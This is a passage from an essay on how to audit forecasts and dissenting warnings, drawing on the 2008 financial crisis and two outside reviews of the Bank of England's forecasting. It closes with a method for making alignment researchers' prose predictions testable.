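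In the speech, published as *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005), he began with managers' pay. In the 1950s and 1960s a bank manager earned a largely fixed salary and had little to gain by taking risks, while nervous depositors could ruin the bank by withdrawing their money. By 2005 mutual funds, hedge funds and similar firms handled much of the public's savings. High returns raised their managers' pay and attracted new customers. Poor returns drove away fewer customers than high returns attracted, so a manager gained more from a good year than he lost from a bad one.

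Rajan thought this tempted managers to take "tail" risks, which cause rare but enormous losses. In an invented example, a manager receives $1 million a year for guaranteeing a $50 million loan that has a 3 percent chance of total default each year. The guarantee costs $1.5 million a year on average, so it is a bad deal for his investors. But he has about a 74 percent chance of going ten years without a default, during which he will seem to be earning money without risk.

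Managers also had a reason to buy what their rivals were buying, since doing so kept their returns from falling far behind. In a boom, many would take the same hidden risk, and low interest rates would push them to take more of it in search of higher returns.

Rajan doubted that banks would stay safe just because they had sold so many of their loans. They usually kept the part of each package that took the first losses, and used the freed capacity on their balance sheets for more complicated business. In the panic of 1998, investors had moved their money into banks, which then lent it to companies that could not borrow elsewhere. Investors might not trust banks that way again, now that banks relied on financial markets to cover their own risks. He concluded that the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown" might have risen, though it was still small. One of his remedies was to make fund managers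 keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

Larry Summers called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite". Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a fuller answer in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005). He argued that individual investors could take more risk without making the whole system more fragile. As evidence, he noted that growth and inflation had been steadier for twenty years, and that banks had kept lending when share prices collapsed and defaults rose in 2001–03. He added that Japan had stayed with the bank-based finance that Rajan considered safest, and had suffered more from financial trouble than any other industrial economy over the previous fifteen years. Kohn also expected firms to restrain their fund managers because the firms had reputations to protect.

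Rajan had anticipated some of this, saying that a fall in share prices may do less damage than a shock to credit and that a long calm does not prove that risk is low. Kohn's weakest evidence was that option prices implied quiet markets ahead, since those prices came from the investors whose complacency was in question. But the point about Japan was fair, and someone listening in 2005 could reasonably have thought the argument was undecided.

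The IMF posted the speech on its website and Rajan repeated his warning elsewhere. But the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that his views had no influence on the IMF's work programme or main reports. This is odd, because Rajan ran the research department, whose staff write the *World Economic Outlook*. The evaluators had heard this blamed on turf battles and disbelief, and they added that nobody was clearly responsible for following up.

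Rajan's position was also weaker than his title suggests. He was a finance professor among macroeconomists, and he told Wallace that he first had to prove he knew some macroeconomics. He tried to build finance into the IMF's country models, but this was much harder than it had looked and seemed less urgent in good times. He left in December 2006. His speech gave his colleagues little to put in a forecast because he offered it as his personal view, with no date and no estimate of losses. Such a warning was easy to leave out, since people at the IMF feared to dissent.

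Rajan has been candid about the limits of his warning. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), he said he had thought a crisis centred on banks and involving a liquidity shortage was possible, but had never expected one this bad. He also couldn't tell at the time whether the banks' new risks were excessive. He deserves a lot of credit for identifying the mechanism, but less for his forecast.

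### Bezemer's twelve

Dirk Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, did not credit Rajan with foreseeing the crisis. In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) searched for people who had foreseen it and set four conditions. They had to explain how they reached their conclusion, predict that a fall in property prices would lead to a recession, put their own prediction on public record, and give some indication of timing. Rajan did not meet the timing condition, and neither did Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements.

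Twelve people passed, including Dean Baker, Robert Shiller of Yale, Nouriel Roubini of New York University, Wynne Godley of the Levy Economics Institute and the Australian economist Steve Keen. The others included a stockbroker, the writer of an investment newsletter and a Danish graduate student, Jens Kjaer Sørensen, who had written his thesis on house prices.

Bezemer knew that someone who keeps predicting a crisis will eventually be right by chance. He reasoned that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, so a shared way of thinking would suggest real insight. He believed he had found one in all twelve forecasters, who worried about debt and distinguished wealth created by production from gains in asset prices. He called this an accounting view of the economy, in which the analyst tracks who lends to whom and what each group owes.

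The approach starts from the fact that one person's spending is another's income. If one part of the economy spends more than it earns, other parts must together earn more than they spend, by the same amount:

$$\text{private balance} + \text{government balance} + \text{foreign balance} = 0$$

Each balance is income minus spending. The foreign balance is what the rest of the world earns from the country minus what it spends there, so it is positive when the country runs a trade deficit. The table gives an invented example, as percentages of GDP.

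| Sector | During the boom | After households and firms cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Households and firms | −6 | −2 |
| Government | +2 | −1 |
| Rest of the world | +4 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

In the boom, the government takes in more than it spends, and foreigners sell the country more than they buy from it. Households and firms must therefore spend 6 percent of GDP more than they earn, and in this example they borrow the difference. If their debts start at 100 percent of GDP and GDP stays the same, the debts reach 130 percent after five years. At some point they or their lenders grow cautious. In the second column they still borrow, but less, and the fall in spending cuts other people's incomes. Tax revenue drops, which pushes the government into deficit, and people buy fewer imports. So a recession can begin when borrowing slows, before anyone defaults.

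The equation is true in every year, so it can't predict anything by itself. The forecast depends on a judgement that private borrowing cannot continue at that rate. Godley's full model had more than sixty equations and a separate banking sector, and every payment in it had to come from somewhere and go somewhere. Bezemer contrasts this with a commercial model used in American policymaking, which had about 600 variables but no explicit financial sector. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that ran it put the probability of a recession below 50 percent. The recession began that December, but one event can't show that a probability of, say, 40 percent was wrong.

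Godley's own forecasts are easier to check. In *Seven Unsustainable Processes* (Godley, 1999), he declined to make a short-term forecast and wrote about the next five to 15 years. A press release for the paper, which the Levy Economics Institute (2024) keeps online, contained a bolder forecast that the expansion might last another year or two, with a warning of a deep or prolonged recession afterwards. A recession came in 2001, but it was mild. Godley's institute later credited government stimulus with preventing a severe one. That may be right, but a forecaster can explain away almost any failed warning this way, so an auditor should decide beforehand which excuses to accept.

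In April 2007 Godley and his colleagues forecast that American growth would slow almost to zero by 2008, then recover towards 3 percent in 2009–10. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes official forecasts for Congress, expected growth to average 2.85 percent from 2007 to 2010. Godley's group was right that growth would slow and roughly right about when, but the recession was far deeper than the slowdown it had forecast.

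Bezemer's wider claim is much weaker than Godley's record. Only Godley, Keen and the economist Michael Hudson presented explicit accounting models. Two of the others belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which emphasises saving and production, and the British writer Fred Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices. Bezemer's second condition also helped produce the agreement he found, because anyone who explains how falling house prices could cause a recession is likely to mention household debt, whatever theory they hold.

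He also began with people who had been right. To show that accounting models help, he would have needed to find everyone who used them in 2005, including those who gave no warning, and compare them with people who used other methods. Like Palley, he did not count false alarms. *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, his shorter version of the argument, published by the Levy Economics Institute, therefore went too far in claiming that these analysts had shown that bubbles can be identified.

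Keen's case shows how easily an audit can credit a warning too soon. In December 2006 he wrote that debt would bring Australia a recession and that the domestic economy might already be in one. In mid-2009 Bezemer supported him by citing official forecasts that Australian output would shrink that year. But output grew, and Australia was one of the few rich countries to avoid a recession. Keen's forecast for his own country was therefore wrong, although he was right to fear a debt crisis.

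### How many warnings were luck

City AM's *Ignore the cranks* objected to all such lists because, with so many cranks making predictions, "the odd one is bound to guess right eventually". Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how far this is true.

Suppose 1,000 people comment on the economy. Ten have real skill at spotting a crisis and 990 have none. Before a crisis, 60 percent of the skilled people give warning, which is 6 people. Only 2 percent of the unskilled people give warning, by chance, but that is about 20 people. Since about 6 of the 26 people who gave warning are skilled, someone who gave warning has about a 23 percent chance of being skilled.

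The warning is still some evidence of skill, because about a quarter of the 26 people who gave it are skilled, compared with 1 percent of all commentators. But a newspaper that interviewed all 26 as skilled forecasters would be wrong about the other three-quarters, and it would miss the four skilled people who stayed silent.

A second crisis makes it much easier to tell the groups apart, provided that the unskilled guess afresh each time. On average, 3.6 of the ten skilled people would warn before both crises, compared with 0.4 of the 990 others. Someone who had warned before both would have a 90 percent chance of being skilled. This is evidence in favour of Shiller's skill, since he published a book about overpriced shares in March 2000, just as the market peaked, and called house prices "very anomalous" in 2005.

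But some commentators predict disaster every year. If 30 of the 990 do so, the chance that a person who warned is skilled falls to about 11 percent after the first crisis and is still about 11 percent after the second. These commentators never miss a crisis, so an auditor can't identify them from their successes alone and has to check what they said in years without a crisis.

### The economists who feared a different crisis

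Many eminent macroeconomists were worried before 2008, so the popular story that economists saw nothing is only half true. *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018), Prospect's review of a book by the historian Adam Tooze, makes this point. Tooze gives a brief account in *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

These economists shared the IMF's fear that global imbalances would end in a collapse of the dollar. Asian governments had accumulated trillions of dollars in claims on the United States and might sell them suddenly. Some economists expected chaos, while Paul Krugman expected a painful adjustment with some benefits.

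The crisis began when American and European banks stopped lending to one another. The Chinese government did not sell its American government bonds. Frightened investors wanted those bonds more than ever, and the dollar rose.

Tooze thinks the economists missed this because they treated flows of money between countries as a reflection of trade. Suppose American investors lend European banks $1 trillion and the banks put the same sum into American mortgage securities. The two flows cancel out, so an economist who watches only the net balance would miss both. But the banks now owe $1 trillion that they may have to repay at short notice, and they may be unable to sell the securities. America's trade deficit with the euro area was modest and did not show how much European banks had borrowed.

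The same trillion would cancel out of the three-sector equation above. Godley's accounts were therefore good for spotting households that borrowed too much, but in that simple form they could not show a run on international banks. Tooze's remark that accounting identities show almost nothing about causes applies both to the forecasters Bezemer praised and to the economists who feared for the dollar.

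The economists who predicted a dollar crisis have one good defence, which is that their warnings may have made American officials more careful. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, did work hard to reassure Beijing. If there is evidence that people prevented a crisis by acting on a warning, an auditor should not count that warning as a false alarm. The defence is limited here, because Tooze argues that even if China had sold its American bonds, panicking investors would still have wanted them, and central banks would have bought them if demand had faltered. The economists were right that something was wrong, but a regulator who followed their advice would have been watching the wrong institutions.

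### How to score a dissenter

An auditor should begin with a group chosen without regard to who turned out right, such as everyone who published on American housing or banking in 2004. The same rule would apply to dissenters in alignment research. The auditor then collects every forecast each person made over at least the preceding ten years and scores each forecast in four steps.

Auditors should record each warning in its original words, with the date and place it appeared. Before looking at the outcome, they should write down what would count as success and by what date. Kurt Richebächer, a newsletter writer among Bezemer's twelve, predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst in "the foreseeable future", which no outcome could have contradicted for years. Baker's forecast was better because anyone can check how wrong it was. He predicted that American output would shrink by 0.7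 percent in 2007. It grew by about 2 percent, and the recession began that December, so he was wrong about the year but close.

People who know the subject should assess a warning's stated mechanism by breaking the argument into steps and checking each one. They should do this without seeing the forecasters' names, since a famous name can make a vague sentence look profound.

For each person who gave warning, the auditors should count the false alarms and the calm years in which that person correctly gave no warning. They should keep a separate list of warnings that officials acted on.

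Auditors should score the later forecasts of the people who gave warning, using the same rules. Forecasts made after an auditor starts keeping score are the best evidence, because nobody can select them for their success.

The first two steps already give quite different results for the people discussed here.

| | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, 2005 | None, and only a "small" probability | Good: hidden risks, herding and banks short of liquidity all mattered |
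| Godley and colleagues, April 2007 | Close, but far too mild | Good on household borrowing |
| Keen on Australia, 2006 | Wrong | Plausible, but the recession did not happen |
| Economists who expected a dollar crisis | Often open-ended | Wrong: no Chinese sale, and the dollar rose |

The four scores should stay separate. A central bank that wants to know when to act needs people who predict dates well, while one designing rules for banks can learn more from Rajan. If an auditor adds the scores, someone with a sound mechanism and no date will look the same as someone who named the right year for a bad reason.

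### Dissent after the crisis

Critics of mainstream economics received more money and attention after 2008. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) began in 2009 with a $50 million pledge from the investor George Soros. It has since funded research and conferences by orthodox economists and by heterodox economists, who work outside the mainstream framework of optimising households and markets that return to balance.

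Students at the University of Manchester also founded the Post-Crash Economics Society, and complained that their lecturers taught one school of thought as if it were the whole subject. In 2014 student groups from about twenty countries published a joint letter asking for pluralism, by which they meant more schools of thought, a wider range of methods and more contact with other social sciences.

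University teachers responded with CORE, a free online course led by Wendy Carlin of University College London, with early support from INET. Its students study inequality, financial instability and environmental damage early on, instead of spending their first months on idealised markets. Many campaigners were disappointed that CORE updated mainstream economics without teaching rival schools on equal terms. But there was a reasonable case for this choice, since a first-year student who learns five schools of thought may not learn to use any of them.

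Bezemer wrote in 2009 that even the top hundred economics journals ignored the accounting approach, and the journal version of his own paper, *Understanding financial crisis through accounting models* (Bezemer, 2010), appeared in an accounting journal. But heterodox economists did gain some readers. In 2016 Bank of England staff published a model of the British economy built on Godley's kind of accounts, which suggests that his ideas had reached policymakers.

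There is less evidence that they gained posts. In France, heterodox economists asked the government for a separate university section that would make its own appointments, because they thought the existing one shut them out. The government considered the plan but dropped it after leading economists objected, including Jean Tirole, who had won the Nobel prize in 2014. Keen lost his job when his university closed its economics programme, though he later became head of a school at Kingston University in London. Individual careers like his prove little, so an auditor would need to compare appointments before and after 2008 for candidates with similar publications.

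Dissenters already in the mainstream did better. Economists were more willing to accept a new subject from colleagues than a new framework from outsiders. Rajan won several prizes and became governor of India's central bank in 2013. Tooze describes a new field, macrofinance, whose members study how large banks expand and shrink their lending across borders. He says regulators now use this work to monitor about thirty of the largest banks.

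## Checking years later whether anything changed

Within a few years of the crash, economists had disclosure rules, models that included banks and more funding for dissenters. It is harder to establish whether the profession as a whole now works differently. An auditor can compare what economists published before and after the failure, or wait for the next large shock and see how wrong the forecasters are and how quickly they correct themselves. Researchers have made that comparison several times, and the inflation of 2021–23 made the second test possible.

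### What economists wrote about

Aigner, Aistleitner and colleagues made the broadest count in *The Focus of Academic Economics* (2018). They collected 443,424 articles published in 417 journals between 1956 and 2016, and compared 2001–06 with 2008–13. To track changes in subject, they used 99 journals that supplied keywords throughout. Of the 15 most common keywords before the crisis, 13 remained in the top 15 afterwards. "Financial crisis" rose from 132nd place to 12th. Its frequency quadrupled from about one article in 500, but it still appeared on fewer than one in 100.

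Aigner and colleagues also listed the 400 or so most-cited articles in each period, and 251 articles appear on both lists. They concluded that economists had paid more attention to financial instability without making major changes in theory or method. They contrasted this with the Great Depression, which helped bring about Keynes's revolution in economics.

The keywords are weak evidence about method, since an article on monetary policy gets the same label whether or not its model includes banks. The citations are better evidence because economists usually cite the work they build on. But lists of famous articles change slowly in any field, and an auditor would need the overlap between two earlier periods to know whether 251 is a lot. The comparison also stops early, in 2013. Keynes published his *General Theory* in 1936, seven years after the 1929 crash, and the same interval after the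 2008 crisis ends in 2015.

Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022), in *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They studied 14,270 working papers from 1999 to 2016 by members of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network that includes many of the best-known economists. Working papers circulate before journals accept them, so they show a reaction sooner. The share containing the word "crisis" rose from 8 percent in 1999–2007 to 14 percent in 2008–16.

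Levy and colleagues also used topic modelling, because a word count can't show which aspects of a crisis people studied. A computer groups words that tend to occur together into topics, then estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic. Of 500 topics, nine concerned crises, and their share nearly tripled after 2008. Members of the NBER's international finance programme had been studying crises all along, mostly in emerging markets. Those in asset pricing and corporate finance had hardly mentioned crises before 2008 and then reacted most strongly. The increase reached the three leading finance journals about two years later.

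Levy and colleagues called economists "slow to see" but "fast to act". The second description is generous, because economists were following events. The number of crisis papers rose after indexes of financial instability had risen. Economists' interest in repo (short-term loans secured on bonds and similar assets) and securitisation, which were at the centre of the 2008 panic, fell sharply from 2013. They may have answered the main questions by then. But if researchers study a danger only when it is in the news, they will be late for the next one too.

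Thiemann and Priester (2024), in *Bridging the gaping hole*, looked for more lasting change by analysing the content and citations of more than 69,000 journal papers on macroeconomics and finance from 1990 to 2019. The two subjects had developed separately for decades but moved closer together after the crisis. A new field, macro-finance, grew between them, which Tooze also describes.

Central bank economists wrote an unusually large share of this work, and much of it first appeared at the central banks themselves. Thiemann and Priester attribute this to the "macroprudential" duty that central banks gained after 2008. They now had to watch over the safety of the financial system as a whole, and their staff needed research to do it. On this account, the gap that critics had complained about began to close when central banks needed the missing research for their own work. The drawback is that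 central bankers now write much of the research that others would use to judge how well central banks watch the system, and many central banks can stop their staff from releasing a paper.

### Who edits the journals

In the most recent study, Baccini, Barabesi and Debernardi (2025), in *Exploring the Shape of Economics*, compared journals instead of articles. They took the journals in EconLit, the American Economic Association's index, for 2006, 2012 and 2019. For 2019 they had data on 909 journals, 30,675 members of editorial boards and more than 260,000 authors. They measured how closely each pair of journals was linked in four ways: by editors, by authors, by the works that their articles cite and by the content of their abstracts. For editors, the measure is

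$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{editors in common}}{\sqrt{\text{editors of A} \times \text{editors of B}}}$$

If one journal has 25 editors, another has 36, and six people serve on both boards, the similarity is 6 divided by 30, or 0.2. Baccini and colleagues then merged the four kinds of link into one network for each year and compared the networks on a scale where 1 means an identical structure. Between 2006 and 2019 the figure was 0.999.

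Baccini and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of link contributed to the merged network after controlling for the other three. In 2006 editors and cited works contributed about equally, but in 2012 and 2019 editors clearly contributed the most. They suggest that editors act as gatekeepers, deciding who belongs to which community of authors by choosing the papers. One cluster of 33 journals, which they call the core, contains the five most powerful journals and most of the leading macroeconomic ones. Another cluster of 33 contains post-Keynesian and other heterodox journals. These journals cite much the same works as the core, probably because heterodox economists discuss mainstream research while mainstream economists ignore theirs.

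The figure of 0.999 is less surprising than it looks, because farm economics journals will go on sharing editors with one another whatever happens to banks. The measure may also be too coarse to detect moderate change, since it gives 0.984 when it compares the 2006 networks of editors and authors, which are two different groups of people. It also covers only the relations between journals, and these would have stayed just as close if every macroeconomic journal had started to print models with fragile banks. A comparison with a period when economics did change would help. The database of editorial boards goes back to 1866, so researchers could run the editors' part of the test on the decades around the Depression.

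### Why the four verdicts differ

The studies appear to disagree because they measured different things.

| | What they compared | Result | Change they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aigner and colleagues | Keywords and most-cited articles, 2001–06 and 2008–13 | Mostly the same subjects and sources | New methods applied to old subjects; anything after 2013 |
| Levy and colleagues | Vocabulary of NBER papers, 1999–2016 | Crisis topics nearly tripled | New theory expressed in familiar words |
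| Thiemann and Priester | Macroeconomics and finance papers, 1990–2019 | A new subfield joined the two | Whether economists in other areas took notice |
| Baccini and colleagues | Links between journals in 2006, 2012 and 2019 | Almost no change | Changes that neighbouring journals made together |

A profession can change its topics quickly, because an economist can write about banks next year with the tools she already has. Methods take longer to change, because people have to learn and teach the new ones. Hierarchy changes most slowly, because the people who could change it have done well under it. The four results can therefore all be true. Economists turned to new topics, some built a new subfield, and much the same network of editors kept deciding what to publish.

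Whether that counts as reform depends on what went wrong. If macroeconomists failed because they had left finance out, the new subfield fixes the problem. If Palley was right that the profession shut out dissenters, he would have predicted the stable network of editors, and a surge of papers about crises does little to address his criticism. An auditor should therefore decide which kind of change the diagnosis calls for before counting anything. The most direct way to check for a change in method would be slow but simple. The auditor would draw a random sample of macroeconomic papers from 2006 and 2019, hide the dates, and have readers record whether lenders in each model can fail.

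### Two outside reviews of one central bank

In late 2022 British inflation reached 11.1 percent, more than eight points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. The episode tested whether forecasters had learned to study their own errors, though not whether economists had learned the particular lesson of 2008, because mortgage lending had little to do with the inflation. The Bank is a good case to study because outsiders reviewed its forecasting after both failures.

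The Bank's governing board, the Court, commissioned the first review in May 2012 from David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve. He examined the forecasts of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. The Bank of England's 2013 speech *Forecast errors* quotes his judgement that they were noticeably worse than before the crisis and "marginally worse" than outsiders' forecasts. The committee had kept expecting too much growth and too little inflation. For example, it had expected inflation to fall below 1 percent by 2010, according to City AM's *Bank told forecasts are flawed*. Most other economists expected nearly 2 percent, and in January 2010 the figure was 3.5 percent. Stockton warned that the committee's usual explanations could become a "catechism of forecast errors". Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability* reported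 that he also criticised the committee for not analysing its errors systematically and with numbers.

Stockton offered 21 options for change. In March 2013 the Bank of England (2013) answered each in a table. It had already adopted four or would do so immediately, planned to adopt nine, wanted to think about four and declined four. Nearly all the plans had a target date of late 2013. Three of the declined options would have given more prominence to individual committee members' views. The fourth was a separate staff forecast, which the Bank thought might confuse the public.

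Ten years later the Court asked Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's former chairman, how the Bank should forecast "in times of high uncertainty from big shocks and structural change". *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) drew on about 60 interviews, a staff survey and three weeks inside the Bank, where he sat in on the committee's decision of November 2023. He also compared the Bank's forecasts with those of other central banks and outside economists, using the root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily. Four errors of 1, 1, 1 and 7 points average 2.5, but their root mean squared error is 3.6.

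| Error in forecasting inflation one year ahead, in percentage points | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
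| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank. Its errors had almost exactly matched those of outside forecasters, and he mainly blamed the pandemic, broken supply chains and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. But this was another collective forecasting failure, and forecasters will also err together if they share a faulty model. Bernanke allowed for this, writing that any deficiencies were common to central banks in general.

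### Luck at the peak, a fault afterwards

In the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), the Bank's staff tried to separate the two explanations by working out what their mid-2021 forecasts would have been if they had known about the later shocks. Knowing the later energy prices would have removed about half of the error at the peak, and other global surprises account for most of the rest. But after 2022 their medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low, and the staff could not explain this away.

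These reconstructions rely on the Bank's own models, which may be part of the problem, but the pattern of errors is still informative. No British forecaster could be expected to predict a war in Ukraine, so missing the peak was largely bad luck. The later forecasts kept missing in the same direction, which points to a fault. The staff think that workers and firms responded to high prices by pushing wages and prices up further, and that the way they set both may have changed.

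Bernanke had described a habit, which he called incrementalism, that lets such a fault survive. Staff started each quarterly forecast from the previous one and adjusted it a little. If forecasters remove a quarter of the remaining error every three months, nearly a third of the original error is left after a year. Staff and committee members also corrected the models by hand, and repeating the same correction every quarter could hide an equation that had stopped working.

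He also proposed a test for groupthink. If unpredictable events caused the errors, groupthink was probably not to blame, but if people had persistently failed to correct their models or judgements, they might need to hear other views. By that test, the Bank's forecasts raise concern. Its staff found that it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015, and that its wage forecasts showed signs of bias both before and after the pandemic. A simple running tally could have shown the unemployment error building up before the pandemic.

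### What Bernanke asked for, and what Stockton had asked for already

The first four of Bernanke's 12 recommendations concern tools. He wanted the Bank to finish modernising its data software, give staff more time to maintain the models, and replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS, its central DSGE model. The fourth lists what a new set of models should contain, including detailed treatments of finance, housing and energy, and inflation expectations that can drift from the target.

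The next three recommendations concern decisions. Staff should point out large errors and trace their causes. The Bank should reward people for becoming expert in one subject and make better use of its researchers. The committee should also look at alternative scenarios, which show what would happen if, say, energy prices rose or one of its assumptions proved wrong.

Four more recommendations concern the public. The committee should publish some of those scenarios, put less weight on its central forecast, shorten the figures in its policy summary, and drop its fan charts, which use shaded bands to show a range of possible outcomes. The last recommendation is to proceed in stages and spend more money, starting with the tools.

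Much of this was familiar.

| | Stockton, 2012 | The Bank's reply, 2013 | Bernanke, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors | Check forecasts against outcomes more systematically | Yes, by late 2013 | Trace the sources of large errors and question the models behind them |
| Scenarios | Consider publishing some | Yes, by late 2013 | Use them regularly and publish a selection |
| Staff | Encourage people to stay longer in a job | Yes, with a review by late 2013 | Promote people without making them change jobs |
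| Finance | Put more detail into the forecast and its models | Yes, starting with a paper and a seminar on COMPASS | Replace or rebuild COMPASS and model finance in detail |
| Fan charts | Consider changing them | Yes, with a review by late 2013 | Abolish them |

The Bank of England had responded to Stockton. In 2013 it published a fuller study of its errors, *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*, and Bernanke found that it still discussed its errors in print about once a year and occasionally published a scenario. But these had remained small additions to the old routine. Staff in his survey had been in their current role for about three years on average. Of those who had ever been promoted, 45 had moved up only by applying for a vacancy and 18 only within their existing role.

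His account of daily work suggests that staff put off studying old errors because the next forecast always had a deadline. They had to produce a forecast every quarter, using outdated software and models so poorly connected that they often copied results from one model to another by hand.

### What the Bank's critics said

In Reuters' *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms*, published weeks before the review, Michael Saunders, who had left the committee in 2022, complained of a sometimes dysfunctional process in which members disagreed with the Bank's projections. This can happen because the forecast assumes interest rates will follow the path investors expect. If the committee thinks investors are wrong, it publishes a forecast it doesn't believe. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long, mild recession that never came, and Bernanke traced the miss partly to assumptions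 of this kind.

Bernanke recommended giving the central forecast less prominence and warning readers clearly when the committee disagreed with the forecast's assumptions. A more direct solution would be for the committee to publish its own interest rate forecast, as several central banks do, but he considered this too consequential to recommend and left it for later.

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from academics, City economists and others who follow the Bank of England closely. Their later summary, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (2026), reports that much of the comment was about the fan charts, the scenarios and the poor state of the Bank's tools, but that respondents also discussed at length what Bernanke had left out. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* also argued that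 the review left out important issues. It said that the Bank had at first treated the rise in inflation as temporary, probably because it was too confident that people would keep expecting low inflation.

Bernanke told the Bank to stop assuming that such expectations always hold. But like the IMF's evaluators, he put learning ahead of accountability. He described his review as forward-looking and did not trace who had defended that assumption in 2021 or whether anyone had challenged it.

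### What the Bank had done by 2026

On the day the review appeared, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations and promised a public update by the end of the year. CNBC reported that Clare Lombardelli, an incoming deputy governor, would lead the work. The Bank later set out its plans, and Dojan described them in *Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence* as the biggest change since 1997.

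The clearest result is the evaluation of January 2026, in which staff compared the Bank's forecasts with simple statistical models, with COMPASS running without human help, and with a survey of outside forecasters, using only the data available at the time. None of these would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. Coroneo (2025), an outside economist, also judged in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate against common benchmarks. Staff published their code and a technical paper, *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), so others can repeat the tests. They plan further reports.

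After a second failure and a second review, the Bank had also changed how it makes forecasts. It no longer presents them as the committee's "best collective judgement". Staff now propose a forecast, and a majority of the committee has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. In 2013 the Bank had rejected two similar ideas from Stockton, that staff produce a forecast and that members vote on the result.

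The models have changed less. In January 2026 COMPASS was still at the centre of the system, with a better treatment of energy. Staff had adjusted their estimates of how fast interest rates affect the economy and were reviewing supply problems more often. But they still listed wages, prices and inflation expectations, the areas where the errors had persisted longest, as future work. In its annual report, the Bank of England (2026) claimed good progress and said more changes would follow in the year ahead.

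### An owner, a deadline and a published check

The IMF has an even longer record of unheeded advice. Its evaluators noted in 2011 that earlier reports had flagged many of the same weaknesses over the previous 15 years. The IMF had known about them well before the crisis, so another reminder was unlikely to be enough. Some of the evaluators' own advice was also hard to follow up, because a goal like encouraging candour has no clear endpoint. Their proposal for regular outside surveys of staff was much better. If an institution asks the same questions every year and publishes the answers, anyone can see whether its culture is changing.

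Advice also needs someone responsible for carrying it out, and at the British Academy's second forum nobody had volunteered. The Bank's 2013 table listed a next step for each of Stockton's options but did not name anyone to take it. In 2024 the Bank gave this responsibility to a deputy governor, whom the Court and members of Parliament can question.

The Bank produced its fuller study of errors in 2013, as promised, and could then count the task as complete. But a single deadline can't make studying errors a habit. The new evaluation reports are a better design because they are meant to recur and readers will notice if one fails to appear.

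A reform of this kind is most at risk in calm years. Ian Plenderleith, who reviewed the Bank of England's emergency lending of 2008–09, warned in 2012 that the Bank's improved ability to spot financial trouble could fade once the need felt less urgent. The Bank responded by rehearsing emergency lending every year and reporting regularly to its Court. Rehearsals give people a reason to keep up a skill they may not use for ten years. Forecasters could similarly work through an invented shock each year and record how long they took to abandon their old forecast.

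The evidence for these three conditions comes mainly from one central bank, and its second round of reform is only two years old. Stockton's reforms also looked successful at first. The original audit report should therefore set dates for follow-up reviews, perhaps five and ten years ahead, and name someone outside the institution to conduct them using the original criteria.

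## Reconstructing what alignment researchers expected

Bernanke could measure the Bank of England's errors because the Bank had published numerical forecasts. Alignment researchers published far fewer, and for most of the field's history they explained what they expected in essays, parables and forum threads, usually without a probability or a date. An auditor can still judge a claim made in prose, but first has to work out what people claimed, which some of them now dispute.

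### How to make a prose claim testable

Each expectation needs five pieces of work.

1. Find texts from before the evidence arrived. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reviews the field's progress against a list of dangers that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in mid-2022. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. He could not have adjusted his list to fit ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

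2. Quote the claim in its author's words, and note who the intended readers were. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah warns that conference papers are a poor guide to why people did the work, since reviewers disliked talk of general AI. He had heard of one who called a paper technically solid but recommended rejecting it for that motive.

3. Establish how many people held the view. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nobody from MIRI took part, and when it reports that four people held a view, others may have held it without bringing it up. For earlier years, an auditor could draw a random sample of forum posts, hide the authors' names and have several readers record which expectations each post relies on.

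4. As with a dissenter's warning, write down what would have counted against the claim when its author made it. Some claims concern only AI far beyond human ability, and nothing that happens before such AI exists can refute them.

5. Have someone who held the view and someone who rejected it agree on the wording. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (not the economist who defended DSGE models) recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave his probabilities, set a rule for which problem counted as the hardest, and said in advance how the result would change his mind.

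The fourth step also determines how much a later observation is worth. For two rival views, A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{observation})}{P(B \mid \text{observation})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid A)}{P(\text{observation} \mid B)}$$

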